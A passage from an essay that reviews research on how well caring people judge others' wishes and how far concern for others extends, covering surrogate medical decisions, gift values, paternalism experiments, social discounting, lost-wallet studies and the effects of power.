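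If people judge one another like this, it is easier to understand why they look for excuses. Someone who helps and also gains by it may be better liked if others don't see the gain. Anyone who learns how to behave from other people's approval therefore has a reason to hide her mixed motives, from herself if necessary, whether or not she cares about the people she helps.

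## Caring about someone while misjudging what they want

Someone who wants only what is good for another person can still misjudge what that is. From the outside, her mistake can look just like indifference, but it needs a different remedy. Better information about an old man's wishes may be all that a loving but mistaken daughter needs, but it won't change how an indifferent daughter treats him.

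Researchers can use hospitals to study how often caring people misjudge what someone wants, because hospitals provide both carers whose concern is hardly in doubt and a way to check their guesses.

### Deciding for someone who can't speak

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide and has left no instructions, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually the next of kin. They ask the surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment.

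A patient in a coma can't say whether the surrogate chose correctly, so researchers use imaginary cases. In one, the patient imagines that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. The patient says whether they would want the staff to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately guesses the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report the combined results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and almost 20,000 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on these yes-or-no questions.

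Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would have assigned, and neither did surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand compared with those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors did even worse. Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients who can no longer think clearly, found a median agreement rate of 71%, though individual results ranged from 33% to 100%.

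Even these percentages can overstate how well relatives know what patients want, because the questions are often easy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered what to do after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" every time would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

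Some surrogates mispredict a patient's choice because they consider what would be best for the patient instead of what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences, and research finding that surrogates predict better when specifically told to choose as the patient would. A daughter who agrees to an operation may know that her father would have refused it, but think he would have been wrong. The studies count this as a failed prediction, though she hasn't misunderstood him. Other surrogates try to follow the patient's wishes but are still influenced by their own, as were the older couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, who believed that they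 should respect each other's wishes. Some of the couples' errors may have come from differences in the partners' willingness to take risks.

Patients nonetheless seem to want their families to decide, and Shalowitz and his colleagues say that current practice appears to match that preference. They add that it also respects the family's place in the patient's life and may comfort the relatives. They leave open whether patients care more about who decides or what is decided. A patient could reasonably care more about who decides. A man might want his wife to make the decision because she will have to live with it. If so, she could guess wrong about whether he would want a ventilator and still respect his main wish, which was for her to decide.

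### Spouses, friends and grandparents

People might do better with more ordinary matters than a coma, which hardly anyone has practice at imagining. The psychologist William Ickes films two people talking. Each then watches the recording and notes what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments, and the other tries to guess. Ickes scores the guesses from 0 to 100. In a 2011 interview with Meet Innovators, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, he said strangers average about 20, close friends about 30, and married couples about the same as best friends. People can get about 5 just from the general topic and stereotypes. In *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley quotes a slightly higher figure from Ickes, up to 35 for friends and couples.

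Ickes tests passing thoughts, so a husband who scores 30 may still be right about most of what matters to his wife. He may know that she hates her job even if he didn't realize she was thinking about the parking meter.

Presents are a better test of whether people know what someone else wants. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) asked economics students at Yale what their Christmas presents had probably cost and what the presents were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value. In his first survey, students estimated on average that their presents had cost $438, but they would have paid only $313 for them. His second survey asked how much cash students would have accepted instead, which usually produces higher valuations. The average non-cash present was worth 84% of its price to the student who received it. Waldfogel concluded that gift-giving destroys between a tenth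 and a third of the value of the presents.

The second survey also recorded who had given each present:

| Giver | Value of non-cash presents as a share of their price | Share of presents that were cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 99% | 6% |
| Boyfriend or girlfriend | 92% | 0% |
| Parent | 87% | 10% |
| Sibling | 86% | 6% |
| Aunt or uncle | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparent | 63% | 42% |

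These figures are rough, since only eight presents came from boyfriends or girlfriends and the estimate for friends is very uncertain. Grandparents probably care as much as college friends do but know less about what a twenty-year-old wants. They were by far the most likely to give money, which suggests that many of them are aware of this.

Whether presents lose value overall is less clear. The American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015) describes two later studies that found a gain. When researchers interviewed people in train stations and airports, the typical present was worth 111% of its price to the recipient. Another group offered people real money for their presents and got a figure of 135%, though that may be partly because people tend to overvalue things they already own. A present can be worth more than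 it cost if the giver finds something the recipient had never heard of or wouldn't have bought for herself. Leaving out sentimental value makes sense for testing how well givers know people's tastes, but it also leaves out much of the reason people give presents.

### Imagining and asking

People who want to understand someone are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested this advice in 25 experiments. Participants had to read emotions from people's faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, or predict what a spouse would enjoy doing. The experimenters told only some of them to imagine being the other person. About two-thirds of 336 people who had not seen the results expected this to help. Across the experiments, it made participants slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

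Imagining another person's perspective made people less likely to assume that others see things as they do, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. People's own opinions can also be good evidence of what others think. Married people tend to agree, and spouses in a 1987 study would have predicted each other's answers better by assuming they agreed about everything.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements, such as that the family was too heavily in debt. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

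| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they thought best | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| Imagined being the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 | 1.2 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.9 |

Guessing at random would have got about three right. Asking unsurprisingly helped, although the predictors heard only spoken answers and had to turn them into numbers. More surprisingly, those who had asked were not noticeably more confident than those who had imagined what the other person thought or done neither. All the groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. People apparently can't tell from how sure they feel whether they know what someone thinks or have only imagined it.

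The couples who asked about half the statements became more accurate only on that half. The statements were chosen to be unrelated to one another, so learning a partner's view of debt didn't help predict their view of parties. This may help explain why talking things over has done so little to make surrogates more accurate, since a conversation about breathing machines may not reveal what someone would think about dialysis.

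The medical evidence is mixed on whether talking with patients helps surrogates judge what they want. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average, and a 1997 study in which hearing the patient talk about their values helped. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, summarizes research suggesting that such conversations may only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. That could be worse than no conversation, since a surrogate who admits she doesn't know may look for other evidence.

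### Choosing for someone else's good

Asking is less useful to someone who thinks she knows better than the person she asks. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how people behave when they can overrule somebody for his own good. In Cologne, 303 people decided which options a later participant would have. One menu looked like this:

| Option | Today | In six months | Total |
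|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | €11 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 |

Participants could remove any options from another person's menu as long as they left one. They gained nothing by doing so and could send advice instead. They removed the least patient option about a third of the time, but the most patient one only 5% of the time. When they had restricted the menu, they said in about two-thirds of cases that this made the other person better off, and in a quarter that it made him worse off. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." 38% of participants never removed anything, some on principle.

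People intervened just as much when all the payments, including the early ones, were delayed by a week, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. Economists often justify such restrictions by saying that immediate cash tempts people into choices they will regret, but that worry should have led to less intervention when none of the payments was immediate.

They did pay some attention to what the other person thought. In one part of the experiment, they learned whether he considered himself patient and whether he was happy with that. They let an impatient person who often regretted his decisions take less money early than one who was content, but the difference was only about 30 cents.

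Their own preferences mattered more. Among those who restricted the menu at all, the most patient people set a limit about €1 lower than the least patient did. People held others to the standard they met themselves, although impatient people who struggle to save might instead have been the strictest, to spare others their own mistakes. They did the same when asked about government policy. Light drinkers were more supportive of higher alcohol taxes in neighbouring Switzerland, which drinkers there would pay and they would not.

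People also expected others to choose much as they did, so the most patient tended to think that few people would want what they had removed. About 30% of the most patient quarter of restricters underestimated how many people they were overruling, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling them what others had chosen didn't fix this.

The people who removed the worst option had a good reason. Anyone who picks it gives up €9 to get €4 half a year sooner, and is probably confused. But he might instead have run out of money that week and need the €4 for food. The person restricting the menu couldn't tell which was true, and the chooser had no chance to explain.

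### What a question is worth

A little arithmetic shows when someone who wants another person's good should ask what he wants. Suppose the chance that she has misjudged him is 32%, the surrogates' average. A mistake would cost him L, and asking costs c in time, trouble or embarrassment. If she doesn't ask, she can expect to cost him 0.32 × L. If asking would reveal the answer, she should therefore ask whenever

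0.32L > c

If the burden of asking is 10, for example, she should ask whenever his loss from a mistake, L, would exceed about 31. If his answer would be only partly reliable, reducing her chance of error to 20% instead of zero, the question is worth 0.12L, and she should ask when L exceeds about 83.

Someone who wants only to have helped will believe she has, whether or not she guessed right, so his answer is worth nothing to her. She won't give up c to get it, however large L is. She may even prefer not to know, like the students who chose not to uncover the other person's payments.

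This doesn't make asking a reliable test of motive. A helper who wants gratitude has a selfish reason to ask if the recipient is likely to complain about the wrong sort of help. A helper who does care may not ask because she feels sure. If she thinks her chance of being wrong is 5%, she won't ask unless the harm to him from a mistake would be more than 200. Whenever the harm would be between 31 and 200, she skips a question that she ought to ask for his sake. The couples who predicted each other's opinions thought on average that they had missed about 31% of the statements, when they had missed 69%. Anyone that overconfident would value asking at less than half of what it is worth.

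A better test, which also distinguished the two fathers, is to tell her what he wants, so that she needs no effort to learn it, and see whether she acts differently.

The same arithmetic shows when a wrong picture of what someone wants does little harm. If an aunt buys the wrong scarf, her niece loses part of the value of a scarf, and if the niece tells her, next year's present may be better. But the niece may be too polite to object, and then being free to do so doesn't help much. Waldfogel's students exchanged only about a fifth of the presents from aunts and uncles, even though they valued them far below their price.

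Misjudging what someone wants is dangerous when the loss is large and the mistake is unlikely to be corrected. A woman deciding about her unconscious husband can't ask him what he wants, and he can't object afterwards. Her mistake may end his life, or keep him alive for years in a state he would have hated. In Cologne, the later participants didn't know which options they had lost, so nobody could complain about a restriction. In other cases, the carer could easily ask but is too sure to bother. That would be the main worry about Turner's brother, who could ask Turner anything at any time.

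### Expecting too little of other people

People who need help can also misjudge those who might give it, often by expecting too little of them. In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Flynn and Lake had people predict whether others would agree to a direct request for help. Participants underestimated the likelihood by as much as 50%, both in experiments and in everyday settings. Putting people in the position of needing help, rather than of being asked for it, was enough to produce the mistake.

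Some of those who agreed may have done so because it is hard to refuse someone face to face, as the fundraisers in the Chicago suburbs found. But people overlook more than the difficulty of refusing. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley studied 2,118 American adults in imagined, remembered and live situations. People who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to help and how good they would feel about being asked. They were also less interested in asking when they expected the helper to mind.

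Someone who thinks a "yes" is half as likely as it really is will wait until she needs help twice as badly before she asks. Meanwhile, people who would gladly help her don't know that she needs anything, or have to guess what it is. To an observer, this would look the same as if nobody cared. *A Prosociality Paradox* (Epley, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that psychologists have mostly looked for a lack of motivation to explain why people don't help. It suggests that people who are willing to be kind sometimes talk themselves out of it.

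### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

When a patient is in a coma, her doctors and family have to guess what treatment she would want. Shalowitz and his colleagues asked whether a simple rule could guess as well as her relatives. In surveys, most Americans said they would want life-saving treatment if it might leave them able to reason, remember and communicate, but not otherwise. The rule predicted that any patient would want treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of such a recovery. Where a scenario described the outlook only in words, the rule predicted "yes" for a hopeful description and "no" for a bleak one.

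The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than the surrogates' usual 68%, probably because the rule could only be tested on easier scenarios. On average, the relatives' knowledge of the patient gave them no advantage over a rule based only on what Americans in general want. The two may have been wrong about different patients, in which case using both might work better than using either alone.

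A rule could also depend on what sort of person the patient is. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and treatment preferences, and then use the answers of people like an unconscious patient to estimate what she would want.

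More recent proposals would base the prediction on the individual patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. A predictor might help settle such a dispute. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that in many of these cases there is no medically superior option, so the right choice depends on how the patient would have weighed the risks and benefits. It also notes that relatives find it stressful to make that judgement for the patient.

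Patients have strongly supported the use of preference predictors in earlier research, and *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates did too. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided according to what they thought was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Supporters commonly thought that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minorities.

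The second fear has a basis in arithmetic. If 90% of a group would refuse a treatment, a rule that predicts refusal for everyone is wrong about the other 10%. If nearly all the members of one small church would accept the treatment, the rule will be wrong about nearly all of them until somebody adds religion to the data. A relative ought to be better at recognizing exceptions, but the surrogates in the stroke study mostly failed to recognize them.

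Researchers score both relatives and predictors against what people say in advance they would want in a state that most of them have never been in. A predictor that matched every answer could still be wrong about what a patient would want once she was in that state.

Shalowitz and his colleagues suggest asking people, while they can still answer, whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. Someone who trusts her husband's judgement, or wants the decision to be his, could then say so. But many people never put such wishes in writing, and doctors would still need a rule for treating them.

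## How far care extends, and whether it survives temptation and power

The relatives who guessed wrongly about ventilators were at least deciding for someone they loved. If Turner's brother became dictator of everything, he would know Turner and a few other people well, but billions of others would depend on how much he cared about strangers.

### The hundredth person on the list

Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured how generosity falls off with distance in *Social Discounting* (2006). In their task, people imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to an acquaintance at number 100 whose name they may not know. They then make a series of choices that reveal how much money they would give up so that somebody at a particular place on the list could have $75. The amounts followed a simple curve:

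v = V ÷ (1 + kN)

Here v is what a person would give up, N is the other person's place on the list, V is what she would give up for someone at no distance from her, and k is how steeply her generosity falls as N increases. Curves of the same shape describe how people value money they will get later or may not get.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns...*, used the task to compare ordinary adults with people who had done something rare and costly for others, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. For the ordinary adults, before any adjustment for age and sex, V was about $85.50 and k about 0.061. Their model starts counting at the closest person, so N is 0 for number 1 and 99 for number 100. An ordinary adult would therefore give up $85.50 for the person closest to her, and for the hundredth:

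85.50 ÷ (1 + 0.061 × 99) ≈ 12

Among those who had given a kidney to a stranger, k was only about a quarter as large, at 0.016. The two curves give these amounts:

| Place on the list | Ordinary adults | Kidney donors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86 | $86 |
| 10 | $55 | $75 |
| 20 | $40 | $65 |
| 50 | $21 | $48 |
| 100 | $12 | $33 |

An ordinary adult's generosity has halved by about the seventeenth-closest person in their life, who might be a cousin or a colleague. Kidney donors' generosity declines more slowly and doesn't halve until about the sixty-third-closest person.

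Some people would give up more than $75 so that a friend could have $75, which is odd because they could take $80 for themselves, give the friend $75 and keep $5. Perhaps they want to show how close they are to the friend, or don't trust themselves to hand the money over. *Social discounting of pain* avoided this problem by asking about pain, which nobody can pass on afterwards. People still put the person closest to them ahead of themselves and, as with money, were less generous to people they were less close to, so the generosity isn't just a quirk of choices about money.

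People who rank their friends by how much they care about them will naturally give more to those at the top, so the curve is partly true by definition. Booysen, Guvuriro and colleagues (2018), in *Putting a premium on altruism*, therefore asked 113 South African students who each person on the list was, how close they felt, how long they had known each other, how often they talked and how near they lived. Students gave up more for relatives, partners and friends than for acquaintances and strangers, even after the economists allowed for these measures of closeness. For partners, the difference was 45 rand when the other person stood to receive 160. But many students found the task confusing. In about a fifth of the tables, they switched back and forth between keeping the money and giving it away, and the economists had to leave those answers out.

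Nobody knows how far out the formula holds. If it held for everyone, an ordinary adult would give up less than a millionth of a dollar so that the eight-billionth person could have $75. That can't be right, since people send money to earthquake victims they have never heard of.

But somebody with unlimited wealth could help others a great deal even if he cared about them very little. A dictator who would give up only $12 for an acquaintance could make every acquaintance rich without noticing the difference. His weak concern for strangers would matter when they wanted something that he, or somebody he cared about more, also wanted and couldn't share, such as land with a view or the final say.

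### Sitting against a wall for a cousin

Most of these choices involve imaginary money, but Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, asked people to endure real pain. Students held a sitting position against a wall without a chair, which gets steadily more uncomfortable and becomes very painful after about 100 seconds. The longer a student held the position, the more money one particular person received. The students repeated the exercise on different days, each time for a different person.

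At Oxford, 24 students earned 40p for every 20 seconds they held out. They held out longest when the money was for themselves, less long for a parent or sibling, and less again for aunts, uncles, grandparents, nieces and nephews. They held out at least as long for cousins as for this last group, and the men held out longer for cousins, which nobody had expected. A second experiment, with 40 students in London, paid 70p and added a best friend and a children's charity. The general pattern was the same, but the London students held out about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves.

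The psychologists were testing Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. It gives the condition under which natural selection favours a gene for helping relatives:

r × B > C

B is the benefit to the relative and C the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r is the chance that the two share the gene by descent. Since r is one half for a brother or sister and one eighth for a cousin, the benefit must be more than twice the cost for a sibling and more than eight times the cost for a cousin. Madsen and colleagues found broadly the same preference for close kin among Zulu people in South Africa, whose language and customs classify relatives differently from English ones. However, the time people endured did not rise in exact proportion to r anywhere. Moshe Levy and Andrew Lo later reported strong support for the rule when relatives of varying closeness exchanged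 money, in *First experimental evidence supporting Hamilton's rule regarding kin selection in economic decision-making* (2022).

The rule describes how a tendency to help could have evolved, and a student enduring the pain in her thighs need not have been thinking about genes. The experiment also doesn't show that she wanted only to benefit her brother. The experimenters sent him a cheque with a note explaining where the money came from, so he would know what she had done. They checked whether students were repaying past help or expecting help in future, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. But a student might still want her brother to think well of her, and might care less about what her cousin thought.

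### People who go out of their way for strangers

Some people seem to care about strangers far more than most people do, and there is a long-standing disagreement about how. One view is that they feel for strangers what others feel for their friends. The other is that feelings always favour those close to us, so people can be fair to strangers only by using reason to correct for this bias.

In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues compared two groups that one might expect to support opposite sides. The first was 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where a donation will do the most good. The second was 65 people who had given a stranger an organ, nearly always a kidney. The comparison group was 176 people who belonged to neither group.

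The effective altruists and the organ donors were both more generous than the comparison group. The effective altruists said they gave away 15.5% of their income, and the organ donors 10.5%. On a version of the social discounting task, the organ donors gave up the most for others, followed by the effective altruists.

But the two groups differed as one would expect. The organ donors reported more empathic concern than the comparison group, by a little under half a standard deviation. The effective altruists reported no more than the comparison group and were worse at identifying the emotion in a written statement, but better at word problems in which the obvious answer is wrong.

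The psychologists then tested whether empathy and reasoning predicted generosity within each group. They combined several tests into one score for empathy and another for reasoning, and estimated what each score predicted with the other held constant. A figure of 0.33 in the table means that people one standard deviation higher on a score were a third of a standard deviation higher on the outcome. Each cell lists the figure for empathy first, then the one for reasoning.

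| Outcome | Effective altruists | Organ donors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she would make sacrifices for distant strangers | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.18 | 0.33, −0.06 |
| Gives real money to charities that save lives over less effective ones | 0.32, 0.41 | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.03, 0.12 |
| Share of income given away | 0.10, −0.31 | 0.18, −0.14 | 0.25, −0.20 |

Figures smaller than 0.20 could easily be chance.

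In all three groups, people with more empathy expressed more concern for distant strangers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that empathy limits concern to those close to us. Better reasoners were more likely to choose the more effective charity, at least in the two unusual groups, but among the effective altruists they gave away a smaller share of their income. Perhaps reasoning helps people decide where to give and also helps them find reasons not to.

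These are only correlations, and the empathy score combines sympathy with people's awareness of their own emotions and how few psychopathic traits they report. Answers to questions about exploiting others will naturally predict whether people say they would make sacrifices for others. Law and colleagues also had to exclude 87 of the 206 effective altruists who answered, mostly for failing attention checks or sharing an IP address.

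Rhoads and colleagues found a different result for sympathy in their larger comparison. They studied 347 people who had rescued strangers from danger, given organs or bone marrow, or worked for organizations such as Doctors Without Borders. Self-reported empathy did not distinguish this group from 207 other people. However, the group valued distant people more in the discounting task, were unusually modest and unwilling to exploit others, and felt less personal distress in emergencies.

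The lower distress matters for the dispute about Elaine and her electric shocks. If people helped mainly to relieve their own upset, kidney donors should be more easily upset than other people, but in both comparisons they were less so. However, the tests came after the good deeds, and having an operation for a stranger may change how people feel about emergencies or describe themselves.

### When care for one side becomes hostility to the other

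A mother devoted to her son may do terrible things to a boy who bullies him. If caring about some people regularly made people hostile to others, giving a loving person more power would be dangerous for everyone that person didn't love.

Most of the evidence suggests that people can care about their own group without wanting to hurt other groups. *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv, 2008) describes an experiment in which members of two competing groups each received money they could keep or spend. They could spend it in two ways that helped their own group equally, but one of them also took money from the other group. People who gave up money for their group overwhelmingly chose the way that did not harm the other group.

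The study comparing organ donors and effective altruists also measured people's sympathy for members of their own group. Ordinary people with more of this sympathy were more generous in the discounting task and expressed more concern for distant strangers. This fits the view of Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, that children love their parents without being taught to and become good by extending this love to others. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern*, contrasts this with the Golden Rule, which starts from what you would want for yourself. In Mengzi's method, if I want something for my sister, I should notice that other women are like her in the ways that matter, and want it for them too. Schwitzgebel knows of no experiment that has directly compared the two methods for teaching people to care about strangers.

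The gap between people's sympathy for their own group and their sympathy for another seems to predict hostility. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017), Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. People with a large gap were less willing to help the other group and more willing to let it come to harm. Their general level of empathy was a much weaker predictor.

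In real conflicts, people often can't help their own side without harming the other. If two villages depend on one well in a drought, a man who loves his children may fight for the water without hating anybody. Sympathy can also make a conflict more hostile once people have taken sides. Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland (2020) found in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization* that Americans who scored higher on empathic concern were more hostile to the opposing party.

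### Seventeen thousand wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested what people would do for a stranger who had lost a wallet, someone far past number 100 on anyone's list, when they could gain by doing nothing. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries and handed 17,303 wallets to whoever was at the counter. Each assistant said he had found the wallet in the street and was in a hurry to leave. The wallets were clear plastic cases that visibly held a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers waited 100 days to see who wrote to the owner.

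People wrote to the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The share was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that such a consistent pattern was a "very clear, robust finding".

The researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15, in the United States, Britain and Poland. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the US results, and offered the members of the public a bonus for accuracy.

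| Money in the wallet | Share reported (US, Britain and Poland) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Both the public and the economists overestimated how many people would return empty wallets and underestimated how many would return full ones. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that more money would mean more returns.

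Security cameras, the presence of colleagues and differences between American states in the law on lost property didn't explain the pattern, as they might have if the people at the counters had feared getting caught. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so people weren't returning the wallets and keeping the cash. In surveys, people didn't expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

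To measure how much concern for the owner motivated finders, the researchers left the key out of some of the wallets that held $13.45. A key is valuable only to its owner, so it gives a finder no reason to keep the wallet. In the same three countries, including the key raised the share of wallets reported by 9.2 percentage points. About one finder in eleven therefore seems to have written to spare a stranger the trouble of a lost key.

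The nine points may understate how much finders cared about the owner, because some who would have written without the key may have cared too. But finders could also have been following a rule of returning things that matter to people, and it would be hard to distinguish that rule from concern using a key.

Cohn and colleagues attribute much of the increase in returns of wallets with more money to self-image. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, while whether it held a key made no reliable difference. The students who flipped a coin and ignored the result also wanted to think well of themselves, but in the wallet study that wish helped the stranger. Losing $94 also hurts the owner more than losing $13, though, so concern for the owner may explain some of the increase.

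Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, points out that each assistant had apparently just decided not to keep the wallet, which may have prompted the person at the counter to be honest too. In a similar 1948 study, people were alone when they found the lost money. The people at the counter in the wallet study were also at work, and dealing with lost property may have been part of their job.

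Average return rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries. China came last, at 7% for wallets without money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China...*, suspected that the rate was low because the wallets gave an email address for the owner, and ordinary Chinese people seldom use email. They left 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a code that a finder could scan to reach the owner through WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everybody there uses, and 59.3% of finders contacted the owner.

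Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they used only two cities and partly different places, and most of their wallets carried a message encouraging the finder to help. Still, it would be rash to conclude from the first figure that Chinese people care less about strangers. Hung and colleagues also found a motive that the original study had missed: some people suspected a trick, in which the owner would turn up and accuse them of taking money from the wallet. An empty wallet made them more suspicious than a full one, which may be another reason people return full wallets more often. People said they were less likely to contact the owner of an imaginary wallet when it carried a note saying that it was safe to get in touch.

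Each finder was tempted by at most about $94 and had to resist once. A ruler is tempted every day to take much more, from people who may have no way of finding out what he took.

### Giving people power and watching

Mengzi advised King Xuan of Qi, a despot who had invaded a neighbouring state. Its people welcomed his army with food, but he killed or bound them and plundered their goods. Yet he once spared an ox on its way to slaughter because he couldn't bear its frightened look. The ceremony still needed an animal, so he told his servants to use a sheep, which he hadn't seen. Schwitzgebel retells the story to show how Mengzi hoped to extend the king's compassion to his people. The story also suggests that unlimited power needn't destroy a man's capacity for pity, though the king felt it only for what he saw, and nobody could make him look at the people he harmed.

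In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people real power over others' earnings. Leaders decided what they and their followers would earn. They could take more for themselves, but this reduced the group's total earnings. In a first experiment with 478 people, leaders took more at the others' expense when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom in dividing the money. The researchers assigned the amount of power each leader had, so the result can't be due to greedy people seeking it out.

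The first experiment may still not show that power changed anyone. Leaders with more options have more ways to be selfish, and may only have done what they would always have done given the chance. The second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher for honesty on a personality test behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of having power. That looks more like a change in the person, though they may just have learned that nothing happened to leaders who took more.

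The most famous demonstration that power corrupts is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a basement at Stanford University, and stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had told the guards how they wanted the prisoners treated. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam gave no such guidance when they set up another mock prison with the BBC. Their guards were uncomfortable with their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

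Findings that richer people behave less ethically have also held up poorly. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported in *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* that richer people were more likely to cut off other drivers, cheat for a prize and take sweets meant for children. But Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, used surveys of many thousands of people in several countries and mostly found the opposite. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes, some with visible cash inside, to the wrong houses in a Dutch city, and rich households returned more of them than poor ones did. The difference disappeared once the economists accounted for how badly poor households needed the money and for the strain of being poor.

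Wealth isn't the same as power over other people, and a few euros matter little to a rich household. Neither line of research provides much evidence about someone with no equals.

In *People with Disagreeable Personalities (Selfish, Combative, and Manipulative) Do Not Have an Advantage in Pursuing Power at Work*, Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) tested whether cruel people are better at getting power. They measured students' personalities and found out more than a decade later how far they had risen. The selfish and aggressive students had done no better than the others, because having few allies cancelled out what they gained by intimidating colleagues. Ruthlessness may be more useful to someone trying to take over a country, where there is no personnel department to restrain it.

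### Sultans and their brothers

Many men in history have had almost unlimited power over their brothers, and the Ottoman sultans are an especially alarming example. Any son of a sultan could succeed him, and for generations the sons fought for the throne. A law attributed to the fifteenth-century sultan Mehmed II allowed the winner to kill his brothers for the good order of the world. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had nineteen brothers strangled, many of them small children.

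A sultan's brother was in danger because he could replace the sultan, or because somebody else could use him to do it. A sister couldn't inherit the throne, and sultans commonly married their sisters to high officials. If power by itself had turned sultans against their families, their sisters should have been in as much danger as their brothers.

The killing also declined when the succession arrangements changed. Ahmed I, who became sultan in 1603 at thirteen, let his brother Mustafa live. Ahmed had no children at the time, so killing Mustafa might have ended the dynasty. After Ahmed's death the throne usually went to the oldest male of the family, and the others spent their lives locked up in the palace. Some later sultans still killed brothers, and men confined for decades may have felt badly treated. But later sultans killed far fewer of their brothers than earlier ones did, even though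 they had the same formal power over them.

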